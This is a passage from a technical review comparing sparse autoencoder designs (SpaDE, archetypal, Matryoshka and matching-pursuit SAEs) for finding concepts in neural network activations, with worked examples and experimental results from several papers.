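z₁‖x − w₁‖² + … + zₚ‖x − wₚ‖²

For A, the code with 0.7 and 0.3 has a penalty of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while the code with a single active latent has a penalty of 0. Training can lower the penalty by moving prototypes towards the activations that switch them on, or by raising the scale until distant latents switch off. It can't lower the penalty by shrinking the whole code, so SpaDE avoids the bias towards small values that the standard penalty causes.

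### Concepts that differ in magnitude

SpaDE is worth using only if real networks break the standard assumptions. The clearest evidence that magnitude can matter as much as direction comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single hidden vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens chosen at random from 30. The hidden vectors had 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest network repeated 95% of the test sequences perfectly.

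The hidden vector at the end of the input had to contain the whole sequence. To find out how it stored the tokens, Csordás and colleagues edited the vector to change chosen tokens and checked whether the network then produced the altered sequence. If each position has its own linear subspace, replacing the part of the vector in that subspace should change the token at that position. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 hidden units and never in those with 64. In the small networks, subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens reached only 1% accuracy.

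The small networks seemed to use one direction per token and to mark the token's position by magnitude. The first token makes the largest contribution to the hidden vector, the second a smaller one, and so on, like the layers of an onion. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, removes it from the hidden vector and moves on to the next. An edit based on this idea adds the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the chosen position. It worked 87% of the time in networks with 64 units. This scheme needs only 30 directions, while using a separate direction for every token in every position would take nearly 300.

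The onion edit also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The case for onion representations in the small networks also depends on the linear edits failing and on linear classifiers being unable to decode the sequence from the hidden vector.

Onion representations are harder for an SAE's encoder to handle than for its decoder. In the simplified picture, the hidden vector is a weighted sum of 30 fixed vectors, as the decoder assumes. But the weight on a token depends on where the token occurred, not on how strongly some concept is present. A half-space can't select one band of weights without including the larger ones. SpaDE would also need more than one latent. If each layer is much smaller than the one before, the activations with a given token in second place form a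 separate cluster for every possible first token, so isolating them would take about 30 prototypes.

It is also uncertain how much onions matter for language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models are under similar pressure to compress what they store, but they did not test transformers, and their larger recurrent networks learned linear subspaces. The evidence that concepts differ in dimension is more directly relevant to current models. Some language models arrange the weekdays in a plane, and Hindupur and colleagues cite work that found a single direction for the truth of a statement and several axes for safety-related behaviour such as refusal.

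### Clusters in the plane

Hindupur and colleagues compared ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE in four experiments. The first used data similar to the five clusters. Six round clusters of a million points each lay 60 degrees apart in the plane, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. Every SAE had 128 latents, and the researchers varied the settings to get a range of sparsity levels.

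ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded about 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE reached 1 on both. TopK scored about the same on both clusters and did not do especially well on either, although its best latent captured the outer one quite well.

Geometry allows a ceiling of ⅔ here, as it did with five clusters, but the ceiling for ReLU and JumpReLU is slightly lower. Hindupur and colleagues plotted the five best latents for each concept, so the weaker ones may have pulled the figure down, or training may not have found the best boundary. Either way, the prediction that these designs would fail on the inner clusters was correct.

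The result for TopK is harder to interpret. Only one concept is present at a time in the data, but the smallest k that Hindupur and colleagues tried was 4. Their definition of TopK also leaves out the separate biases that isolated A in the five-cluster example. The experiment therefore shows that SpaDE beat this version of TopK, but doesn't separate the effect of sparsemax from that of the biases implicit in the distances.

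All four designs reached similar reconstruction errors by the end of training. TopK with many active latents had the lowest error of all. Hindupur and colleagues attribute this to a solution in which two latents served as coordinate axes for the whole plane, reconstructing every point without identifying any cluster.

### Clusters of different dimension

For the second experiment, the researchers generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions but had the same total variance, so none was easier to reconstruct just because it was less spread out. Each SAE had 512 latents. They divided the error on each cluster by the cluster's variance, so an SAE that always returned the cluster's mean would have an error of 1.

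TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this happened at k = 8. The other three designs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. With one setting, SpaDE's number of active latents matched the dimension of each cluster almost exactly.

Of the four experiments, this one confirms the theory most clearly, but its prediction was also the safest, because TopK can't change k from one input to the next. It gives little reason to prefer SpaDE to ReLU or JumpReLU, which also vary the number of active latents. SpaDE's advantage here was that even when many latents were active, each stayed within one cluster, while some ReLU and JumpReLU latents were active across several clusters.

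### A formal grammar and photographs

The researchers then used activations from trained networks. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch on strings generated from a simple English-like grammar, and trained SAEs with 256 latents on activations from the middle of the network. The parts of speech served as the known concepts, and their activations formed visible clusters that differed in dimension.

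SpaDE's best latent for each part of speech had an F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level differed between parts of speech. TopK needed different values of k to bring the error for each part of speech below 5%. The comparison favored the older designs, because Hindupur and colleagues chose the older designs' best results from a range of settings but gave SpaDE the penalty strength that had worked on the artificial clusters.

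The last experiment used DINOv2, a vision model, and Imagenette, a set of photographs with about 1,500 in each of ten classes. The SAEs had 200 latents and trained on about 200 million activations, counting repeated passes over the same images. SpaDE had the highest F1 score for every class and a perfect score for four: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. It also had latents for things without class labels, such as fins, hands and church windows. Hindupur and colleagues identified these by looking at which parts of the images activated each latent, so they have no F1 scores.

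These two experiments show that SpaDE's advantage extends beyond artificial clusters, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. In the plane, the researchers knew that no line could isolate the inner clusters. For DINOv2, they inferred from the varying F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU that classes differ in linear separability, but poor training could also produce low scores. A linear classifier trained with the class labels would distinguish the two explanations. If it separated a class that the ReLU SAE did not, a suitable half-space would exist and the SAE would have missed it.

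### When several concepts are present

Hindupur and colleagues list several limits of SpaDE. It assumes that concepts are separated by distance. If its codes are too sparse, its latents can respond to special cases instead of a general concept. In the plane, for instance, it split one cluster into two groups. The experiments also used only concepts that exclude one another.

That last limit matters because the ranking can reverse when concepts occur together. Suppose two concepts are each either absent or present with strength 3, along axes at right angles. The possible activations are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). Two ReLU latents, one for each axis, reconstruct all four points, and each is on exactly when its concept is present. If SpaDE has prototypes and matching atoms at the first three points, with a scale of 1, then at (3, 3) the latents for the two concepts are both on with the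 value 0.5, and the decoder returns (1.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 3). A fourth latent with its prototype and atom at (3, 3) corrects the reconstruction, but it also turns off the other two there. If the four points are equally common, the latent for each concept is then off in half the cases where its concept is present. Each added concept doubles the number of combinations, so a design that gives each cluster its own prototype soon runs out of latents.

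In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SpaDE on concepts that do occur together. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained SAEs on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the latent that correlated with it best. Among the SAEs, TopK and a design trained on differences between pairs of activations performed best, and SpaDE had no general advantage. When they made two concepts increasingly correlated in the training data, SpaDE's scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5.

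This result is consistent with the earlier experiments, but it suggests that SpaDE's large lead depends on the kind of concept tested. Mueller and colleagues confirmed that linear classifiers could identify each value of their concepts. Their data therefore satisfied the assumption behind ReLU and contained none of the inseparable concepts that would give SpaDE an advantage.

A more recent comparison also favours a design other than SpaDE. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) took a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello and tried to detect illegal moves from how far its internal state shifts from one move to the next. With the raw activations, a randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time. Of eight SAE designs, including SpaDE and a variant based on angles, the Gated SAE did best, at about 75%. Its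 latents switch on or off independently of each other, as in a ReLU SAE. However, the measure uses the whole code, so it doesn't test whether single latents isolate concepts.

### Concepts as regions

Mueller and colleagues also found that most latents in their SAEs responded to only one concept, but that each concept was spread over many latents. Detecting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten latents. An F1 score for the best single latent doesn't measure how well a group of latents detects a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) developed a theory that covers groups of latents as well as single ones. They treat a concept as a set of activations and ask whether an SAE can pick out the same set.

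They prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else if and only if the convex hull of the concept's activations doesn't meet the convex hull of all other activations. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around points in the plane. This result supports the claim of Hindupur and colleagues that ReLU assumes linear separability, and makes it exact. Cluster A fails the test because it lies inside the hull of the other four clusters.

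For a group of latents, Zhang and colleagues use the region where all of them are on at once. This makes the condition much weaker, because the concept's hull only has to avoid the other activations, not their hull. Cluster A meets this weaker condition. One ReLU latent can be on where x₁ + x₂ < 2, which excludes B and D, and another where x₁ + x₂ > −1, which excludes C and E, so both are on only at A. This confirms that the failure Hindupur and colleagues found concerns single latents.

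Groups of ReLU latents have limits too. The region where all the latents in a group are on is always convex, so no group can select B, C, D and E together without including A. Zhang and colleagues also consider a stricter goal, that the region fit the concept closely and exclude the empty space around it. A group can do this to any desired accuracy only if the concept is convex, and in high dimensions the researchers' bound on the error falls slowly as latents are added. For a concept with 21 dimensions, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many latents.

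Experiments with clusters in the plane agree with the theory. For a concept that no single latent could separate, the best ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.41, and a group of four reached 0.85. With TopK, a group of three raised the score from 0.46 to 0.96. But the right group is hard to find because there are more than 4 billion ways to choose 8 latents from 64, so the researchers ranked latents individually and combined the best ones. Adding a fifth latent to the successful ReLU group cut its score from 0.85 to 0.09, because the new latent was off for most of the concept. The ranking also requires labels for the concept. Groups can therefore show that an SAE represents a known concept, but they are much less useful for discovering unknown concepts by inspecting latents.

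Zhang and colleagues organise the links between concepts and latents in a concept lattice. Each entry pairs a set of activations with all the latents that are on for every activation in the set. The set must also include every activation for which those latents are all on. More specific sets lie lower in the lattice and share more latents. For example, "mammal" would come below "animal" and have every latent that "animal" has, possibly with others. A latent can appear in many entries, so it doesn't have to be matched to a single best concept.

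It also gives a way to test whether an interpretation works in both directions. The researchers found the best group of latents for a concept, then checked which concept that group matched best. Averaged over all conditions, it was a different concept 69% of the time in SAEs with 4 latents, which had to cover 8 or 12 concepts, and 10% of the time with 128 latents. This almost never happened when the group's F1 score was above 0.6, which supports Hindupur and colleagues' use of F1.

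The remaining disagreements were mainly among overlapping concepts. For separate clusters, the mismatch rate with 128 latents was 1% for both ReLU and TopK. For overlapping clusters, the rate was 22% for ReLU and 31% for TopK, even though the researchers chose the best number of latents for each concept.

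## Decoders whose atoms must lie among the data

SpaDE changed the encoder to suit a belief about where concepts lie. An archetypal SAE instead restricts the decoder by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries, and the restriction was meant to fix this.

### Different seeds, different latents

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents from different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once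 for the atoms. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

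The unshared latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the latent was on, compared with an average of 0.72. Each dictionary may therefore contain real concepts that the other lacks, but neither is complete. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up activation space, rather than the set of features the model uses.

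### Atoms as averages of activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same instability in vision models. Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a method that Cutler and Breiman published in 1994. If a₁, …, aₙ are the activations, atom i is

dᵢ = αᵢ₁a₁ + … + αᵢₙaₙ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each atom. Every atom then lies in the convex hull of the data. An ordinary SAE can place an atom in a direction unrelated to any real activation, and Fel and colleagues worry that such an atom reveals nothing about the network.

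Learning a separate weight for each of more than 100 million activations would be impractical. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the activations with k-means clustering and used the 32,000 cluster averages, or centroids, in their place. Because averages miss the extreme points of the hull, a relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance away:

dᵢ = αᵢ₁c₁ + … + αᵢₘcₘ + rᵢ, with ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ δ

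Here c₁, …, cₘ are the fixed centroids, and training adjusts only the weights and the corrections rᵢ. This decoder works with any standard encoder; the main experiments used TopK.

Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs. For dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, they reported:

| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
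|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| Convex NMF (an older method) | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.65 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.89 |

The archetypal SAE was as stable as the older method and reconstructed almost as well as TopK. However, its atoms were much further from the near-orthogonality that the linear representation hypothesis requires. Its coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, was high enough that at least one pair was almost parallel. Its stable rank was 5.89, so a single direction accounted for 1/5.89, or about 17%, of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues regard a low rank as a sign of useful structure.

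Two other tests did not depend on agreement between runs. The first measured how closely the atoms matched the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses to recognise each class. For the classifier ConvNeXt and 32,000 atoms, the average cosine between a class direction and its closest atom was 0.56 for the best relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for TopK. The second checked whether a single latent could detect each object in collages of four objects. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. Since there were 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so TopK barely beat that baseline. The centroids may explain part of the advantage in both tests, since the average of a cluster of similar images may already point towards what they have in common.

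### Where the stability came from

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the constraint did not produce the stability. In the published design, atom i starts exactly at centroid i and every run uses the same centroids, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. The runs differ in their encoder weights and in the order of the data.

Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. They tracked the average cosine distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other dictionary. With shared centroids, the distance stayed at zero. With random starting points, after 50 million tokens it had fallen to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for plain TopK SAEs, so the constraint seemed to slow convergence. The archetypal SAEs might have caught up in a longer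 run, but the experiment provides no evidence that the constraint itself makes dictionaries converge.

Brzozowski and Chung also question the measurement. If activations share a large average component, so do the centroids, and any two atoms built from them will look similar. When they subtracted the mean activation, the average cosine between DINOv2 centroids fell from 0.30 to about zero. Fel and colleagues describe standardising their data, which would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

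If the shared start counts as part of the method, anyone who repeats the procedure will get nearly the same dictionary. This helps with reproducing results, but it is not evidence about the network, because an SAE whose atoms never moved from a fixed start would be perfectly stable. Agreement can also be improved without tying atoms to the data. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that requiring each latent's encoder weights and atom to have a dot product of 1 makes both ReLU and TopK SAEs more stable on Gemma 2 2B.

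### Cones and polytopes

The convex hull also suggests a different idea of what a concept is. In an ordinary SAE, a latent can take any nonnegative value. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines a dictionary's concept cone as the set of all combinations of its atoms with nonnegative weights. Every reconstruction, minus the decoder's offset, lies in this cone. If the weights must also sum to 1, the reconstructions lie in a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and atoms at its corners.

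Suppose the atoms are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) is their average, with a weight of ⅓ on each, so it lies in both the cone and the polytope. Doubling it gives (4, 4), which is still in the cone because a weight of ⅔ on each atom reconstructs it. But (4, 4) is outside the polytope. The atoms' coordinates add up to 5, 5 and 2, so the coordinates of a weighted average can add up to at most 5, and those of (4, 4) add up to 8.

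If concepts are directions, the activation (4, 4) contains the same concepts as (2, 2) at twice the strength. But if they are points, an activation expresses a concept by being close to it, and the network may never produce (4, 4).

An archetypal SAE mixes the two ideas. Its atoms are points among the data, but its latents can scale them to any length, so its reconstructions fill a cone. Good results from an archetypal SAE are therefore not evidence for the hypothesis that concepts are points. SpaDE, whose latent values sum to 1, is closer to that hypothesis.

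The hull may not even limit which directions the atoms can take. Subtracting the mean, (2, 2), from the three atoms gives (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), which surround the origin. A short enough vector in any direction now lies inside the triangle, and a latent's activation can scale it up as far as necessary. The same is true of any centred data that vary in every dimension. So for the standardised activations that Fel and colleagues describe, the constraint rules out no direction, which may explain why it did not make the results of randomly started runs more similar.

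### Sums of convex sets in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms on DINOv2 and found several patterns that do not fit a sparse sum of nearly orthogonal directions. Many atoms formed clusters, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Three latents that encoded position in the image were active across the whole dataset.

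The clustered atoms are weak evidence about DINOv2, because archetypal SAEs had more coherent atoms than TopK SAEs on the same model. The researchers also examined the activations directly and found that, within a single image, the patches' activations lay close to a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the components that encode position were removed.

To explain these patterns, they proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point made by adding a point from one to a point from the other. Under the hypothesis, an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few polytopes, and each polytope covers one kind of property. A patch's activation might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" in a polytope of animals, a point near "brown" in a polytope of colours and a point near "fluffy" in a polytope of textures.

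Their theoretical argument is based on attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens or patches. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, so its output lies in a polytope whose corners are values. The network applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, which gives a point in the Minkowski sum of the mapped polytopes. The proof covers only this step. The network also adds the attention output to the existing activation and applies further nonlinear layers. It recalculates the values for each image, so the corners move, whereas a dictionary of concepts needs corners that stay the same across images.

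Fel and colleagues report three empirical signs, all open to other explanations:

- Straight lines between two activations soon left the data, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. Such paths stay close by construction. The straight lines are awkward for the hypothesis in its simplest form, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex and contains every straight line between its points. The hypothesis can accommodate them if different activations use different polytopes, or if the data fill only part of the sum.
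- About ten archetypes per image reconstructed that image's activations better than the SAE did. But those archetypes were fitted to one image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis with nine components would do at least as well. That the activations fit inside the hull of so few points is more suggestive.
- After clustering, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together. The hypothesis predicts such groups, but so would any theory in which some concepts often occur together.

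The researchers call their proposal a working hypothesis that refines the linear representation hypothesis, and note that their evidence is observational and comes from one model. The proposal makes a testable prediction about steering, which means changing an activation to alter the model's behaviour. If concepts are points, moving an activation towards a concept's point should strengthen the concept until the activation reaches that point, and moving it further in the same direction should weaken the concept.

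They also prove that it is generally impossible to recover the polytopes from the activations alone. For example, a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical one of length 2, but also of that vertical segment and two horizontal ones of lengths 1 and 3. The researchers suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between such decompositions.

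### What agreement between runs can show

If the activations can be decomposed in several ways, two runs can disagree without either being wrong. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues showed this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using synthetic data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run described the plane with different atoms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues expect similar disagreement wherever a concept forms a curve or surface that several sets of atoms can cover equally well (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026).

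Agreement between runs is still informative when they start independently. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Switching off stable latents harmed the reconstruction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, which revealed a failure that was not apparent from automatic explanations of the latents, since these could still score well.

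Checking whether latents reappear across runs can't reveal an error that every run makes. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU SAEs were the most stable, with 81% of their latents reappearing in nearly every run, although these SAEs explained less variance than TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity level. But no ReLU latent can isolate cluster A in the five-cluster example, with any seed.

Even a correct and perfectly stable dictionary might not determine which concepts are present. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while turning on different latents. For example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first atom plus 1.4 times the second, and also the sum of the third and fourth. Both codes reconstruct the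 activation exactly using two latents. Nelson and colleagues therefore measure the stability of codes as well as dictionaries, and treat agreement between runs as necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true concepts.

Choosing between stable dictionaries requires evidence from outside the SAE. Rocchi and colleagues propose using concepts that people have labelled. They train a second model to recognise those concepts, then check whether a few SAE atoms can reproduce each of the second model's concept directions. They consider this only a partial check, because the labels reflect human choices and leave out many concepts an SAE might find.

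## Designs for concepts that form hierarchies

Many concepts are special cases of others. Every corgi is a dog, and every comma is a punctuation mark. The dictionaries described so far are flat, meaning they treat all atoms alike and ignore which concepts imply which. When a flat SAE represents a corgi, the pressure for sparsity favours one latent for "dog" and "corgi" combined over a separate latent for each, because the combined latent would reconstruct the activation just as well.

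### Feature splitting and feature absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using latents that detect a token's first letter, because the correct answer is easy to check. In one SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

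Splitting does little damage if a researcher can find all the pieces, but it matters more when the network uses the broad concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. The direction for punctuation is then part of every narrow atom.

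Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent still appears to work. In another Gemma SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

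Chanin and colleagues checked that the model relies on this contribution. They prompted it for the first letter of "short" and measured how much each latent affected its preference for the right answer. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" component from its atom, that effect disappeared.

They then looked for absorption in hundreds of SAEs. They counted a word as absorbed if a linear classifier could read its first letter from the activation, every latent for that letter was off, and one other latent, aligned with the classifier's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because this rule misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter's main latent is on but only weakly.

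People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts where it should activate but doesn't. This makes absorption a serious problem for anyone using a latent as a detector, for example of deceptive behaviour.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Two atoms are enough to show the cause. Let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and "short" the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1. The word "short" has both concepts, so its activation is (1, 1). Other words that start with S have the activation (1, 0). Two different SAEs reconstruct both activations exactly:

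| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Encoder weights | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Code for other S words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

On "short", the latent values add up to 2 without absorption and 1 with it. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so absorption gives a lower training loss.

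Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. If f₁ and f₂ are the two directions, the "starts with S" latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂, and the "short" latent has the atom f₂ + δf₁. On "short", the latent values are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is correct for any δ. If "short" has frequency p₁₁ and other S words have frequency p₁₀, the average sparsity cost is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀. It falls steadily as δ rises.

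In the proof, the absorbing atom can grow longer than 1, which most SAEs don't allow. Holding its length at 1 weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it. The latent values on "short" then add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. TopK SAEs don't penalize this sum, but absorption frees one of their k latents to reduce the error elsewhere, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them too.

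This example is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. The directions are exactly orthogonal, the half-plane x₁ > 0.5 would isolate "starts with S" perfectly, and both SAEs have the correct atom for "starts with S". The problem is that the loss also assumes the sparsest code is the one that matches the network's concepts, which is false when one concept is always accompanied by another.

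In real networks, the strengths of concepts vary, which can make absorption partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept in synthetic data, its latent had a value of only 0.22 where the true strength was 1, and was inactive where the strength was 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a strict hierarchy.

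### Matryoshka SAEs change the loss

Bussmann and colleagues keep the encoder and decoder of a standard SAE but train it as a series of nested SAEs, like Russian dolls. They choose several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < p, and the first m latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

x̂(m) = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + b′

The loss adds up the errors at all the sizes:

‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(p)‖² + αL

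The last term, αL, is a standard addition that keeps latents from falling permanently out of use.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent comes first in the two-atom example, and the dictionary sizes are 1 and 2. On "short", the absorbing SAE leaves the first latent off, so the reconstruction from that latent alone is (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. In the other SAE, the same reconstruction is (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by λ but now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1. In their toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003.

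The design assumes that general concepts contribute more to reconstructing activations than specific ones, and so take the early places. This is plausible for "punctuation mark" and "comma", but a common specific concept could come before a rare general one. The design also assumes that the chosen sizes separate the levels of the hierarchy. If a general latent and a specific one both fall within the first m₁ places, every term of the loss includes both, so the loss does not discourage absorption between them. Drawing the sizes at random for each batch would separate any two latents in some batches. Bussmann and colleagues tried this, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma 2 2B.

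For the main experiment they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest of which was 2,048. The baseline was BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each activation. With 40 active latents on average, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
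| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. On most measures they improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, whereas other designs often got worse. They took about 50% longer to train. They also explained slightly less variance, as one would expect if absorption had been helping the baseline to reconstruct. The baseline had ten times as much absorption, yet it would have ranked higher on reconstruction and sparsity alone.

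*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that different training runs find the same ones. The loss also does not record which specific latents belong under which general one.

### How language models arrange hierarchical concepts

A different remedy starts from evidence about the geometry of hierarchies. Park and colleagues (2024) studied how language models represent categories such as "dog" and their members. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, two of whom also worked on that study, summarise the result as a sum:

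"corgi" = "dog" + "corgi, given that it is a dog"

The part of the "corgi" vector that distinguishes a corgi from other dogs is orthogonal to the "dog" vector. The corresponding parts for all the breeds lie in a low-dimensional space, where they form the corners of a polytope and may overlap a good deal.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* turns this into a condition on dictionaries called conditional orthogonality. Give every atom a level in the hierarchy. The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

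dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever atoms i and j are on different levels

Conditional orthogonality lets atoms on the same level overlap by any amount, so it is looser than near-orthogonality within a level but stricter between levels. It is also stricter than the "corgi" sum requires, because "dog" must be orthogonal to the atoms for makes of car as well as those for breeds of dog.

The evidence for this geometry has limits. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues examined the unembedding layer, which converts the final activation into scores for the next token, and only concepts that a single token can name. SAEs usually work on earlier layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) confirms that language models separate categories from coarse to fine, but attributes the pattern to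 how often words appear near one another and concludes that the pattern need not involve exactly orthogonal concept directions.

### MP-SAE changes the encoder

One-step encoders struggle with overlapping atoms, such as those for breeds of dog. For this reason Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built MP-SAE, which replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. It keeps track of a residual r, the part of the activation that it has not yet explained, which at the start is the whole activation minus the decoder's offset. Each step does three things:

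1. Find the atom dⱼ with the largest dot product with r.
2. Add that dot product to the value of latent j.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution: replace r with r − (dⱼ·r)dⱼ.

The encoder has no weights of its own, because it uses the atoms for its dot products. Training adjusts the atoms by gradient descent through all the steps.

For an example, take three atoms of length 1:

- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- corgi, given dog: (0, 1, 0)
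- greyhound, given dog: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

"Dog" is orthogonal to both breeds, and the breeds overlap by 0.6. If the activation contains "dog" with strength 1 and "corgi" with strength 2, then x = (1, 2, 0), and its dot products with "dog", "corgi" and the other breed are 1, 2 and 1.2. The first step picks "corgi" with the value 2 and leaves the residual (1, 0, 0). The dot products are now 1, 0 and 0, so the second step picks "dog" with the value 1. The residual is then zero, and the code matches the original strengths exactly.

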